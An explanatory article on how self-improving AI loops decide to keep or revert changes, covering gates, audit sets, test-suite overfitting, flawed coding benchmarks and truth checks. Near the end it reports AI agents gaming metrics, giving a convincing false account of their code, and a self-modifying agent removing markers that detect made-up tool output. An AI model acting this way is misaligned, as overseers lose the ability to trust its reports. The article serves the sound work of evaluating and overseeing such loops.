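# How self-improving AI loops keep or revert their own changes

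## What is a keep-or-revert loop?

A keep-or-revert loop is a procedure in which an AI system changes a program, a model or its own instructions, measures the result, keeps or undoes the change, and starts again. Programmers and researchers have long worked this way by hand. Language models can now carry out every step themselves, including thinking up the change and writing the code for it, and a loop left running overnight makes about a hundred attempts. Nobody looks at most of those attempts while the loop runs, so the quality of the final version depends heavily on the rule for deciding which changes to keep.

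The loop has four parts. The version currently in use is the *incumbent*. A *proposer*, usually a language model, suggests a modification, and the incumbent with that one modification applied is the *candidate*. The *gate* is the rule that decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, writes the step in symbols. With cₜ for the incumbent in round t and c′ₜ for the candidate:

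cₜ₊₁ = c′ₜ if the gate accepts the candidate

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ if the gate rejects it

Each round therefore starts from whatever the gate last accepted. A good change gives every later candidate a better starting point, but a bad one stays until another change happens to remove it. The simplest gate is the *greedy gate*, which keeps any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's. ZayxShawn describes it as nearly universal. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) uses the same rule. Its agent compares each new neural-network design with the current "champion", and a better design becomes the champion. The agent runs only one experiment at a time, which is slow but ties each result to a single change.

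A keep-or-revert loop can change almost anything that a computer can save and restore. ZayxShawn's experiments change only a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. *SAGE* (2026) changes skills, the reusable know-how that an agent draws on for a type of task. Other loops change the tools an agent can call, ordinary program code, or the scripts that train a model. *Athanor* (2026) changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its team of agents runs post-training jobs (the training a model gets after its first pass over a large body of text) and keeps a shared record of saved models, measurements and notes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts that a system can update while in use: prompts, external memory, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), and the full set of weights.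 Much of the current work leaves the weights alone. In July 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported on a widely read post in which the AI researcher Lilian Weng located self-improvement in the "harness", the prompts, tools and control code around a model.

### One round of autoresearch

The best-known example is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a small but real setup for training a language model and lets it experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026). One file holds the data preparation and scoring code, and nobody changes it during a run. The agent edits only `train.py`, which holds the model and its training procedure. The human edits a third file, which holds the agent's instructions in plain English.

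In each round the agent looks at the current code and picks an idea, such as a higher learning rate. It edits `train.py` and saves the edit as a commit, a snapshot in the version-control program git. Then it runs the script, which trains a model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up, and prints a score. If the score has improved, the commit stays and the next round starts from it. If not, the agent resets the code to the previous commit.

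The instructions in an adaptation of *autoresearch* for Apple computers also cover runs that take too long or crash. The agent kills any run that passes ten minutes and treats it as a failure. After a crash, it may fix a typo and try again, but it drops an idea that is fundamentally broken. It logs every attempt in a table that git does not track, so the record of a failed experiment remains after the reset removes its code.

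The score is validation bits per byte. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits: one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, none at all for certainty. The scoring code adds up these losses over text that the model did not train on, and divides by the length of the text in bytes, B:

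bits per byte = (1/B) × Σ (−log₂ pᵢ)

A lower score is better. An average per token would depend on how the model splits up text, because a model with a large vocabulary makes fewer but harder predictions. Dividing by bytes removes that effect, so Karpathy can compare different designs fairly. The fixed five-minute limit also makes comparisons fairer. A bigger model may learn more from each training step, but it completes fewer steps before time runs out, and the score reflects both. However, the time limit means that results from different hardware are not comparable.

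In autoresearch, fixed code computes the score, but the agent that proposed a change also decides whether to keep it, and its instructions leave room for judgement. Under the Apple version's instructions, an improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth keeping if it adds twenty lines of ugly code, but definitely is if it comes from deleting code. They also allow a change that worsens the score by less than 0.003 if it increases training speed by more than 25%.

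### What the runs found

In March 2026 Karpathy's agent posted the log of an overnight session of 126 experiments. The score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a drop of 2.8%. This means the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next byte rose from about 50.1% to 51.1%. The agent began by applying changes that had worked in an earlier session, such as halving the batch size, and these produced some of the gain. It then spent most of the night on new ideas. The most successful were changes to weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, and to the scale of the random weights from which training starts.

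*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run that drew more attention, in which the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, roughly one for every 35 attempts. Garry's List reports two shorter runs that kept a larger share of their changes, 15 of 83 and 29 of 276. Shorter runs would be expected to keep a larger share if the easy gains come first, but three runs are too few to settle this.

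Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. This "time to GPT-2" is how long a machine with eight H100 chips takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a standard set of tasks. On 4 March 2026, the best time on the leaderboard of *nanochat*, the Karpathy project that autoresearch takes its training code from, was 2.02 hours. The 20 changes cut that to about 1.8 hours, and a second round of autoresearch cut it to 1.65.

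The 11% speed-up is stronger evidence than the fall in bits per byte, because the loop didn't use the larger model to select the changes. But it measures the combined effect of all the changes, so three or four could account for nearly all of it while others did nothing.

Strictly speaking, Autoresearch does not improve itself. As Kahn points out, the agent tunes a different, much smaller model and leaves its own code and weights unchanged. Some critics also said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for model designs and settings that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. Karpathy replied that the older architecture searches were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. That dispute is about how changes are proposed. The decision to keep or revert a change has the same form whether a system modifies itself or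 another program, and whether the change came from a language model or a random number generator.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The survey found no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

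### From proof to measurement

The idea of a program that rewrites itself under a strict acceptance rule is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its initial code and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. A built-in searcher generates proofs until it finds one showing that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is, and the program then makes that rewrite.

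If the program is left unchanged, it goes on searching, so the value of leaving it unchanged includes any better rewrite it might find later. A rewrite that passes this comparison is therefore the best one available, given the axioms and the computing resources, and the machine cannot accept a small gain that blocks a larger one. A greedy gate can accept such a gain, because it compares only the two current scores.

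The proofs are hard to find. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Some proofs do not exist, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. Others would take more time or memory than the machine has. For language models, nobody knows how to write axioms from which one could prove that a reworded prompt will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, called proof "impossible in practice" for most changes and tested their self-modifying coding agent on benchmarks instead.

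A benchmark score is only an estimate, because it comes from a limited number of tasks and varies by chance. The gate scores candidates on a set of tasks called the *validation set*. In autoresearch, this is text kept out of training. In ZayxShawn's main experiments, it is 40 school mathematics problems, and the gate uses the same 40 in every round. Reuse saves money, since fresh problems with known answers are scarce. But a loop that tries hundreds of changes against the same problems will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those problems, even if the agent never sees the answers.

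Checking whether kept changes were real improvements requires an *audit set*, a set of fresh tasks that the gate never uses. ZayxShawn sets aside 120 other problems for this purpose. Machine-learning papers usually call this a test set or a holdout, which is different from the test suites that programmers run on their code. If the loop's decisions depend on the audit set, it becomes a second validation set. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which adapts the autoresearch instructions to medical AI, therefore sets a maximum number of rounds and uses the test set only after the loop has finished.

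*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) gives a clear example of what an audit can find. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used an autoresearch-style loop to search for the best way to combine 23 forecasts of euro-area growth into one. Three separate runs made 661 experiments in total, and the gate scored each candidate on its forecast errors for the years up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the search had ended, and scored the winning methods on it once. The table shows each winning method's error divided by the error of a simple average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 beats the average.

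| Run | Validation period (to 2016) | Audit period (2017–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three advantages shrank on fresh data, and run 3's vanished. The validation scores did not predict this, since run 3 had scored better than run 1. The evidence for the other two advantages is also weak. The audit period has only 36 quarters, and if run 2's method were no more accurate than the simple average, chance would still produce a lead this convincing about 13% of the time. For run 1, the figure is 18%. Shin adds that a language model's training data may include information about those years, so the holdout may not be a completely fresh test.

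Percentages of that kind come from a *hypothesis test*, which measures how easily luck alone could explain a result. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both attempt the same 40 tasks. They do equally well on 30 of them, so those tasks don't show which is better. The other ten are *discordant pairs*, tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds. The candidate wins six and the incumbent four, so the candidate scores five percentage points higher and a greedy gate keeps it. The test assumes the *null hypothesis* that the candidate is no better. If the two are equally good, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss. Ten tosses give six or more heads 38% of the time, so a lead of six to four is very weak evidence that the candidate is better.

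The *error level*, written α, is the highest chance the user will tolerate of accepting a useless candidate. ZayxShawn uses 0.05, a common choice. In the example, a candidate would need at least nine wins out of ten to pass. Luck alone produces nine or more wins about 1% of the time, but it produces eight or more about 5.5% of the time, which is just over the limit. A candidate that truly wins 70% of discordant pairs would get nine or more out of ten only about 15% of the time, so with so few tasks the gate would usually reject a real improvement. Using more tasks reduces this problem, but each one costs money and takes time to run.

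An error level of 0.05 means that a candidate no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of being kept. If a loop tests 100 such candidates and no others, the gate will still keep up to five on average, and all of them will be mistakes, so the error level does not guarantee that 95% of kept changes are good. The greedy gate sets no such limit, so it is bound to keep some candidates because of luck. *SAGE* combines a test of this kind with a cap on *regressions*, which are tasks that the incumbent solved and the candidate fails. With its settings fully relaxed, the rule becomes the greedy gate.

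### Outcomes and evidence

Besides keeping or reverting a change, a loop can pass the decision to a person, which is called *escalation*. A lecture by ai4scientist on the loop's inner workings describes three settings. The first keeps a candidate if its score beats the previous best and reverts it otherwise, the second keeps everything while the agent is exploring, and the third makes the agent "pause and ask". *Autoresearch* has no setting for escalation. Its Apple version forbids the agent to ask whether it should continue, because the human might be asleep, and the loop runs until somebody stops it.

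The decision to keep or revert a change can rest on three kinds of evidence. Tests check whether the candidate still does particular things correctly, and each one passes or fails. Truth checks assess whether a system's statements are correct, which is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer and much harder for a paragraph of history. Baseline comparisons measure the candidate's score against that of an earlier version, usually the incumbent.

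Many loops rely on comparison alone. In Autoloop, a tool from GitHub Next, the user names a goal, the files that the agent may change and a command that prints a number, and the loop keeps a change only if the number improves. The procedure in the ai4scientist lecture can also require the agent to run a test suite after a better score. If the suite fails, the agent gets two attempts to fix the problem before it must revert the change. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, also used both kinds of evidence when he applied a variant of autoresearch to Liquid, the company's software for filling in web-page templates. According to Willison (2026), Lütke's script ran Liquid's test suite and then reported benchmark scores, and the resulting code processed templates 53% faster with 61% fewer memory allocations.

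## What can a test suite tell the loop about a change?

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite gives the gate a pass or failure for each behaviour that somebody thought to check, but no information about the rest of the program's behaviour.

When a change is meant to fix a known fault, the gate needs two groups of tests. Some tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix. Others already pass and must keep passing, which guards against regressions. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, uses both groups, as OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A fix counts only if every test in both groups passes, and the model that writes it never sees the tests.

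Many loops have no particular fault to fix, so their only tests are the ones that must keep passing. An edit that does nothing passes all of these, so the gate also needs a score that the edit should raise. Kenny (2026) calls the tests a "floor" in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, a developer's account of running such loops. The tests protect what the program already does, while the results of real requests show what to improve next.

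*Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization* (Smith, 2026) gives a simple example, in which Claude was used to improve a file compression program over ten rounds. The score was the total size of the compressed files divided by their original size, so lower was better. The program also had to meet two pass-or-fail constraints. Decompression had to restore every file exactly, and neither compression nor decompression could take more than 300 seconds per file. Without the first constraint, a program that threw the data away would get a perfect score. That constraint also applied to each file separately, so a gain on one file could not make up for damage to another.

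A loop can save time by running its quickest checks first and stopping at the first failure. Suppose it produces 100 candidates. A ten-second compile step eliminates 20 of them, a one-minute test suite eliminates 30 more, and the remaining 50 go on to a ten-minute benchmark. The batch takes about 10 hours of machine time, against almost 19 if every candidate goes through every check. Kenny's rounds check that the system is healthy, then run the tests, and only then send a real request. A quick check saves time without changing the outcome if it stops only candidates that the gate would have rejected anyway. A compile step meets this condition, but a quick score on five tasks doesn't, because a good candidate can do badly on five tasks by chance.

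### A patch that passes every test and is wrong

Suppose a shop charges £4 for delivery but delivers orders of £50 or more for free. Its program's condition for free delivery is `total > 50`, so a customer who spends exactly £50 is wrongly charged. The suite's test for a £50 order must start passing, and its other two tests, for £20 and £80 orders, must keep passing. The proposer changes the condition to `total > 49`.

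| Order | Correct charge | Incumbent | Candidate | In the suite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20.00 | £4 | £4 | £4 | Yes |
| £49.50 | £4 | £4 | £0 | No |
| £50.00 | £0 | £4 | £0 | Yes |
| £80.00 | £0 | £0 | £0 | Yes |

All three tests pass, so the gate keeps the change, but the correct condition is `total >= 50`. The candidate fixes one order value and gets every value between £49 and £50 wrong, all of which the incumbent handled correctly. If the shop sells many items at £49.99, the change does more harm than good. A fourth test, at £49.99, would have caught the error.

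Even the correct condition might leave the same bug elsewhere in the code. If the page that displays the basket has its own copy of the rule, it will keep showing £4 for a £50 order. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the company that makes the coding agent Devin, includes checks for agents that fix a bug in one path through the code but leave it in a sibling path.

A test suite can also fail a correct change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to tests that require a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message, or that check for behaviour nobody asked for. They attribute the opposite error, passing wrong code, to tests that cover too little. Both errors happen without any attempt to game the tests.

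If a correct change fails the tests, the loop wastes one attempt, and perhaps more if the proposer reads the log and gives up on a good idea. Letting a wrong change pass can do more harm, since later candidates build on it.

How much a pass proves also depends on the proposer. Let q be the share of candidates that are right, a the share of right candidates that pass, and b the share of wrong candidates that pass. Then:

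share of passing candidates that are right = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose a test suite passes 90% of right changes and 10% of wrong ones. If half of all proposed changes are right, 90% of those that pass are right. If only one in twenty is right, 32% of those that pass the same tests are right.

### Evidence from automatic program repair

Researchers faced this problem well before language models could write code. GenProg, the best-known early program-repair system, fixed bugs in C programs by deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in the same program. It favoured the variants that passed more tests and stopped when one passed them all. In 2012 its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 real bugs in open-source software.

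Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Some of the original test scripts had checked only a program's exit code, which reports whether it finished normally, and ignored its output. When the researchers checked the output too, GenProg had passing patches for only 18 of the bugs. They then examined those patches and found correct ones for two bugs.

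Most of the reported patches amounted to deleting functionality. Deletion is an effective way to pass a weak test suite because deleted code can't crash, and the suite may not test what it did. The researchers also built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same weakness without judging patches by eye. They used IntroClass, a set of 998 bugs in short C programs that students wrote for a programming course. Each assignment has two independent test suites. The repair systems, GenProg and the related TrpAutoRepair, used one suite, and the researchers scored the results on the other, hidden suite, which served as an audit set. The repairs were unlikely to raise the share of hidden tests that passed. If a program already passed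 most tests, a repair was as likely to break hidden tests as to fix them. This is *overfitting*: the patch fits the tests used to make it but not the behaviour they are meant to check. The students' own fixes overfitted too, and the automatic repairs were no worse. Suites that covered more of the program led to better patches.

GenProg's edits were close to random, so its success rate is a poor guide to a loop that runs a 2026 language model. A better proposer raises q in the formula above, but it doesn't lower b, the share of wrong changes that pass. It might even raise b, because a capable model's mistakes look more like correct code.

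### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The best recent evidence on correct changes that fail tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that experts had already cleaned up. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 for the benchmark's release in August 2024. AI companies quoted scores on it at model launches until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting them and asked others to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

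OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality outside the description. One of those problems came from a change that fixed three issues in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

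The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full benchmark, and the audit did not examine 362 of its problems. Choosing problems that o3 often failed helped the audit find correct changes that fail the tests, but made it poorly suited to finding wrong changes that pass.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that the models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django problem, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from Django's release notes. When a test has a hidden requirement, a model that has memorized the answer can therefore pass where a good programmer would fail.

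OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of those broken, and a separate team of engineers found 249. The audit also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose that as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review for 4.1%.

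OpenAI says programmers wrote many of the strict tests to confirm one specific change to one project, not to judge other solutions. A loop that reuses a project's existing tests has the same problem, which matters most when the proposer tries to restructure the code.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including leakage checks and a list of the hidden requirements its tests assume. Such a list would be useful to anyone who runs a loop, since a requirement the proposer doesn't know about can cause repeated unexplained reverts.

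### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition introduced FrontierCode in June 2026 to reduce both errors and to measure things that ordinary tests miss. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the code, would merge the change. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. FrontierCode therefore combines pass-or-fail constraints with a score, as Smith's compression loop does.

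Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add, or require a language model to review the code against written instructions. Another model can adapt the tests to the names used in the candidate, so that a correct solution doesn't fail over a function name. But a model allowed to edit tests may change them so that they no longer catch a real failure.

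Behavioural tests cannot detect some flaws, as a task described by Lu and colleagues shows. The agent must send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical to that of a correct solution, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the parts of each warning will go to different places. The maintainers had decided that this flaw should block a change from being accepted. In a keep-or-revert loop, hidden assumptions of this kind can build up over many accepted changes while every test still passes.

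Cognition released version 2.0 on 27 October 2026, with more projects, larger changes and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should infer from the code even when the instructions leave them out. Human work needed correction too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one that the project had actually merged, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged versions. The new version lowered every model's score, some far more than others:

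| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These results predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A solution can lose points for problems that wouldn't stop a maintainer from merging it, so the scores are somewhat lower than the share of solutions a maintainer would accept.

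It is unclear how much more accurate FrontierCode's verdicts are, because Cognition describes its 81% improvement in two different ways. In one place it is a reduction in wrong solutions that pass, compared with SWE-Bench Pro. In another it is a reduction in both kinds of error combined, compared with leading benchmarks generally. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which makes them harder for outsiders to audit. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* does provide a second set of measurements, from its own run of FrontierCode 2.0 with 132 tasks and three attempts at each.

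Few people who run a loop overnight can spend 40 hours writing criteria for each task. But the limits on files and lines take little work, and a gate can apply them to every candidate.

### Tests that give different results on the same code

A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The cause may be timing, a network connection, random numbers or the machine. OpenAI lists the operating system and the Python version among the reasons some of the original SWE-bench tests failed spuriously. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on only the 484 of 500 problems that Epoch has validated on its own infrastructure.

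If a loop automatically reverts any change that fails a test, even slightly flaky tests can make it discard many good changes. Suppose 20 tests in a suite each fail at random 1% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so the loop will revert nearly one in five harmless changes. For each of these, the log will record a failure that the change did not cause.

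Flaky tests can also make the loop keep a useless change. Suppose the test that must start passing succeeds by luck in 5% of runs. If the loop makes 50 attempts that fix nothing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them passes. The gate then keeps that attempt, and the loop moves on without having fixed the fault.

The usual remedy for flaky tests is to run a failed test again. If the gate allows three tries and accepts any pass, it will almost never revert a change because of a test that fails 1% of the time. But if the candidate introduces a bug that appears in 30% of runs, a single run catches it 30% of the time, while the three-try rule catches it only 2.7% of the time, because all three runs must fail. It is safer to run the failed test several times on both the incumbent and the candidate. If the incumbent fails just as often, the failure is no evidence against the change.

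Kenny records no score when the whole environment is at fault. Each round begins by restoring the same data, services and code, and checking that the restoration worked. Otherwise, missing data can look like bad reasoning by the model, and the loop may spend its next rounds trying to fix something that already works.

### When the loop writes its own tests

A long run needs new tests, and the agent that makes the changes can easily write them. FrontierCode automatically checks that such tests fail on the original, faulty code. This catches any test that would pass no matter what the code did.

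Requiring a new test to fail on the old code and pass on the candidate does not expose a test that repeats the agent's own mistake. In the delivery example, a proposer that wrongly sets the free-delivery threshold at £49 might write a test that requires free delivery on a £49.50 order. The test fails on the incumbent, which correctly charges £4, and passes on the candidate, which contains the same error as the test. If the test joins the suite, every later candidate that charges the correct amount will fail it, and the bug becomes permanent.

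Kenny's loop is allowed to add a check for a failure it has observed, but not to weaken an existing check or lower a threshold. This stops the agent from removing tests that its changes fail. A person has to remove any bad test, so somebody needs to read the new ones.

The same procedure builds up the regression suite. When a candidate solves a task that the incumbent could not, and the gate keeps it, the task joins the group that must keep passing. With Pₜ for that group in round t:

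Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ ∪ {tasks newly solved in round t}

Each of Kenny's rounds closes a single gap, adds a deterministic check for the new behaviour, and then sends the original request again. If round 50 undoes a gain from round 5, a test fails.

A growing suite takes longer to run and becomes harder to pass. If the 20 flaky tests in the earlier example become 100, the share of harmless changes that the gate reverts rises from 18% to 63%. The problem is worse when the incumbent is an AI agent, because its results vary from run to run. Kenny points out that one perfect run shows that success is possible but is little evidence of reliability. If the incumbent solves each of 30 tasks 90% of the time, it will solve all 30 in a single run only 4% of the time, so a gate that requires all 30 to pass would reject an exact copy of the incumbent 96% of the time. The loop can instead wait to add a task until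 the incumbent has solved it in many repeated runs, or it can allow a limited number of regressions, as *SAGE* does.

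## Can the loop check whether an output is true?

A loop that produces research reports, answers or documentation can't rely on a test suite alone, because its output contains claims about the world and usually nobody has listed beforehand which claims would be true.

Loops check truth in six ways. From roughly strongest to weakest, these are a formal proof checker, a comparison of the agent's report with a log of what it ran, a comparison with reference answers, a check of each claim against sources, a language model's verdict, and the system's agreement with itself. The stronger checks rely less on a language model's judgement but apply to fewer claims.

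### Proofs

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. A small core program does the final checking, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof. The model can guess freely, because the checker will reject a proof with a wrong step.

The checker confirms the formal statement, which may differ from what the user had in mind. Suppose a loop must write a sorting function and prove it correct, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, with a valid proof. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The gate must reject proofs that add convenient axioms or use Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing step.

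Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof that a rewrite was useful, and such proofs are rarely available. Proving that one output is correct is much easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the version that produced that output will do well on the next task.

### Reports and execution logs

If an agent reports that it trained a model three times and got an average score of 0.82, the machine's log can show whether it did. This check needs no knowledge of the subject, and an ordinary program can do much of it.

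A reader who sees only a model's report of its work can easily miss that the report is false. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, described running Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The automatic graders correctly marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account was so convincing that peralice suspected a bug in the graders. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about research runs at Arcadia Impact, describes a similar case. A researcher who knew the task well missed that one agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric, and the team found out by analysing the logs.

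A loop can compare a method's description with its code before training a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent methods for training bad behaviour out of small language models. Each agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and the system froze the paper so that the agent couldn't later change the description to fit its score. A language model then compared the paper with the code, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out an important detail. Any later edit to the code needed new approval.

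Comparing an agent's report with its log works only if the agent can't alter the log. Zhang and colleagues' self-modifying agent, for example, removed the markers used to detect made-up tool output. Honest mistakes can also go undetected. If an agent tests a drug on the wrong data and accurately describes what it did, the report and the log will agree, even though its conclusion about the drug may be wrong.

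### Reference answers

The gate can compare an output with a stored reference answer. To score school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues take the last number in the model's reply, ignore commas and currency signs, and look for an exact match. A match shows that the final answer agrees with the key, but the reasoning or the key itself may still be wrong. The method also requires questions with known answers.

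TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, was for several years the standard truthfulness benchmark. It has 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Each question comes with lists of true and false answers. The benchmark still has uses, and truthfulness was one of the areas used to test SAHOO, a framework for limiting drift in self-improving systems. But the answers have been public for years, so a newer model may have memorised them. A single truthfulness score also doesn't distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that is lying.

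Newer evaluations measure these problems separately. Four of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied concern truthfulness:

| Failure | What the model does | Benchmarks used in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | MASK |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source does not support | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact |
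| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently instead of signalling what it does not know | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, verbalized ECE, AbstentionBench |

The distinction matters for a gate because a change can reduce one failure and worsen another. For instance, training a model to sound less certain might reduce overconfidence but make the model quicker to give in to a user who is wrong.

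### Claims and sources

A long answer rarely has a single reference answer. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead splits a biography into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google searches and had a language model read the results. The basic score is:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

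Checking each claim against a source catches a false date in an otherwise good paragraph, and the log of rejected claims shows the proposer what to fix. But the source may be wrong or out of date, and true claims can mislead by omission. A gate that relies only on precision, the share of claims that sources support, also favours short answers. If a biography makes 20 claims and sources support 18, it scores 90%. A candidate that keeps only the five safest claims scores 100%, so the gate accepts it even though the reader learns much less.

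Many current checks, including RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, test only whether a given document supports a claim. Chen and colleagues use SummEdits, which tests whether a summary is consistent with the original text, as a further check that the agents never see. Supplying the document removes the uncertainty about what a search will return, but a false claim copied faithfully from a bad source will pass.

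AI companies also publish overall hallucination rates, which depend heavily on how the company runs the evaluation. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported rate changed from 4.2% at 3:11 p.m. on launch day to 2% at 5:20 p.m. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance. The revision also lowered Astra's rate relative to Sol's, from about a third to about a fifth.

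In a keep-or-revert loop, revising the evaluation like this could look like progress. If the loop compares the current version's stored score from the old evaluation with a candidate's score from the new one, even an exact copy of the current version could seem to halve the error rate. The loop therefore needs to rescore the current version whenever the evaluation changes.

### A language model as judge

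A language model can judge almost any output, including an essay or a research plan that has no answer key. Its approval shows that the output looks good to that model under that prompt. If the proposer and the judge have learned the same mistake, the judge will probably approve outputs that contain it.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

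The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance and most of the other models are indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

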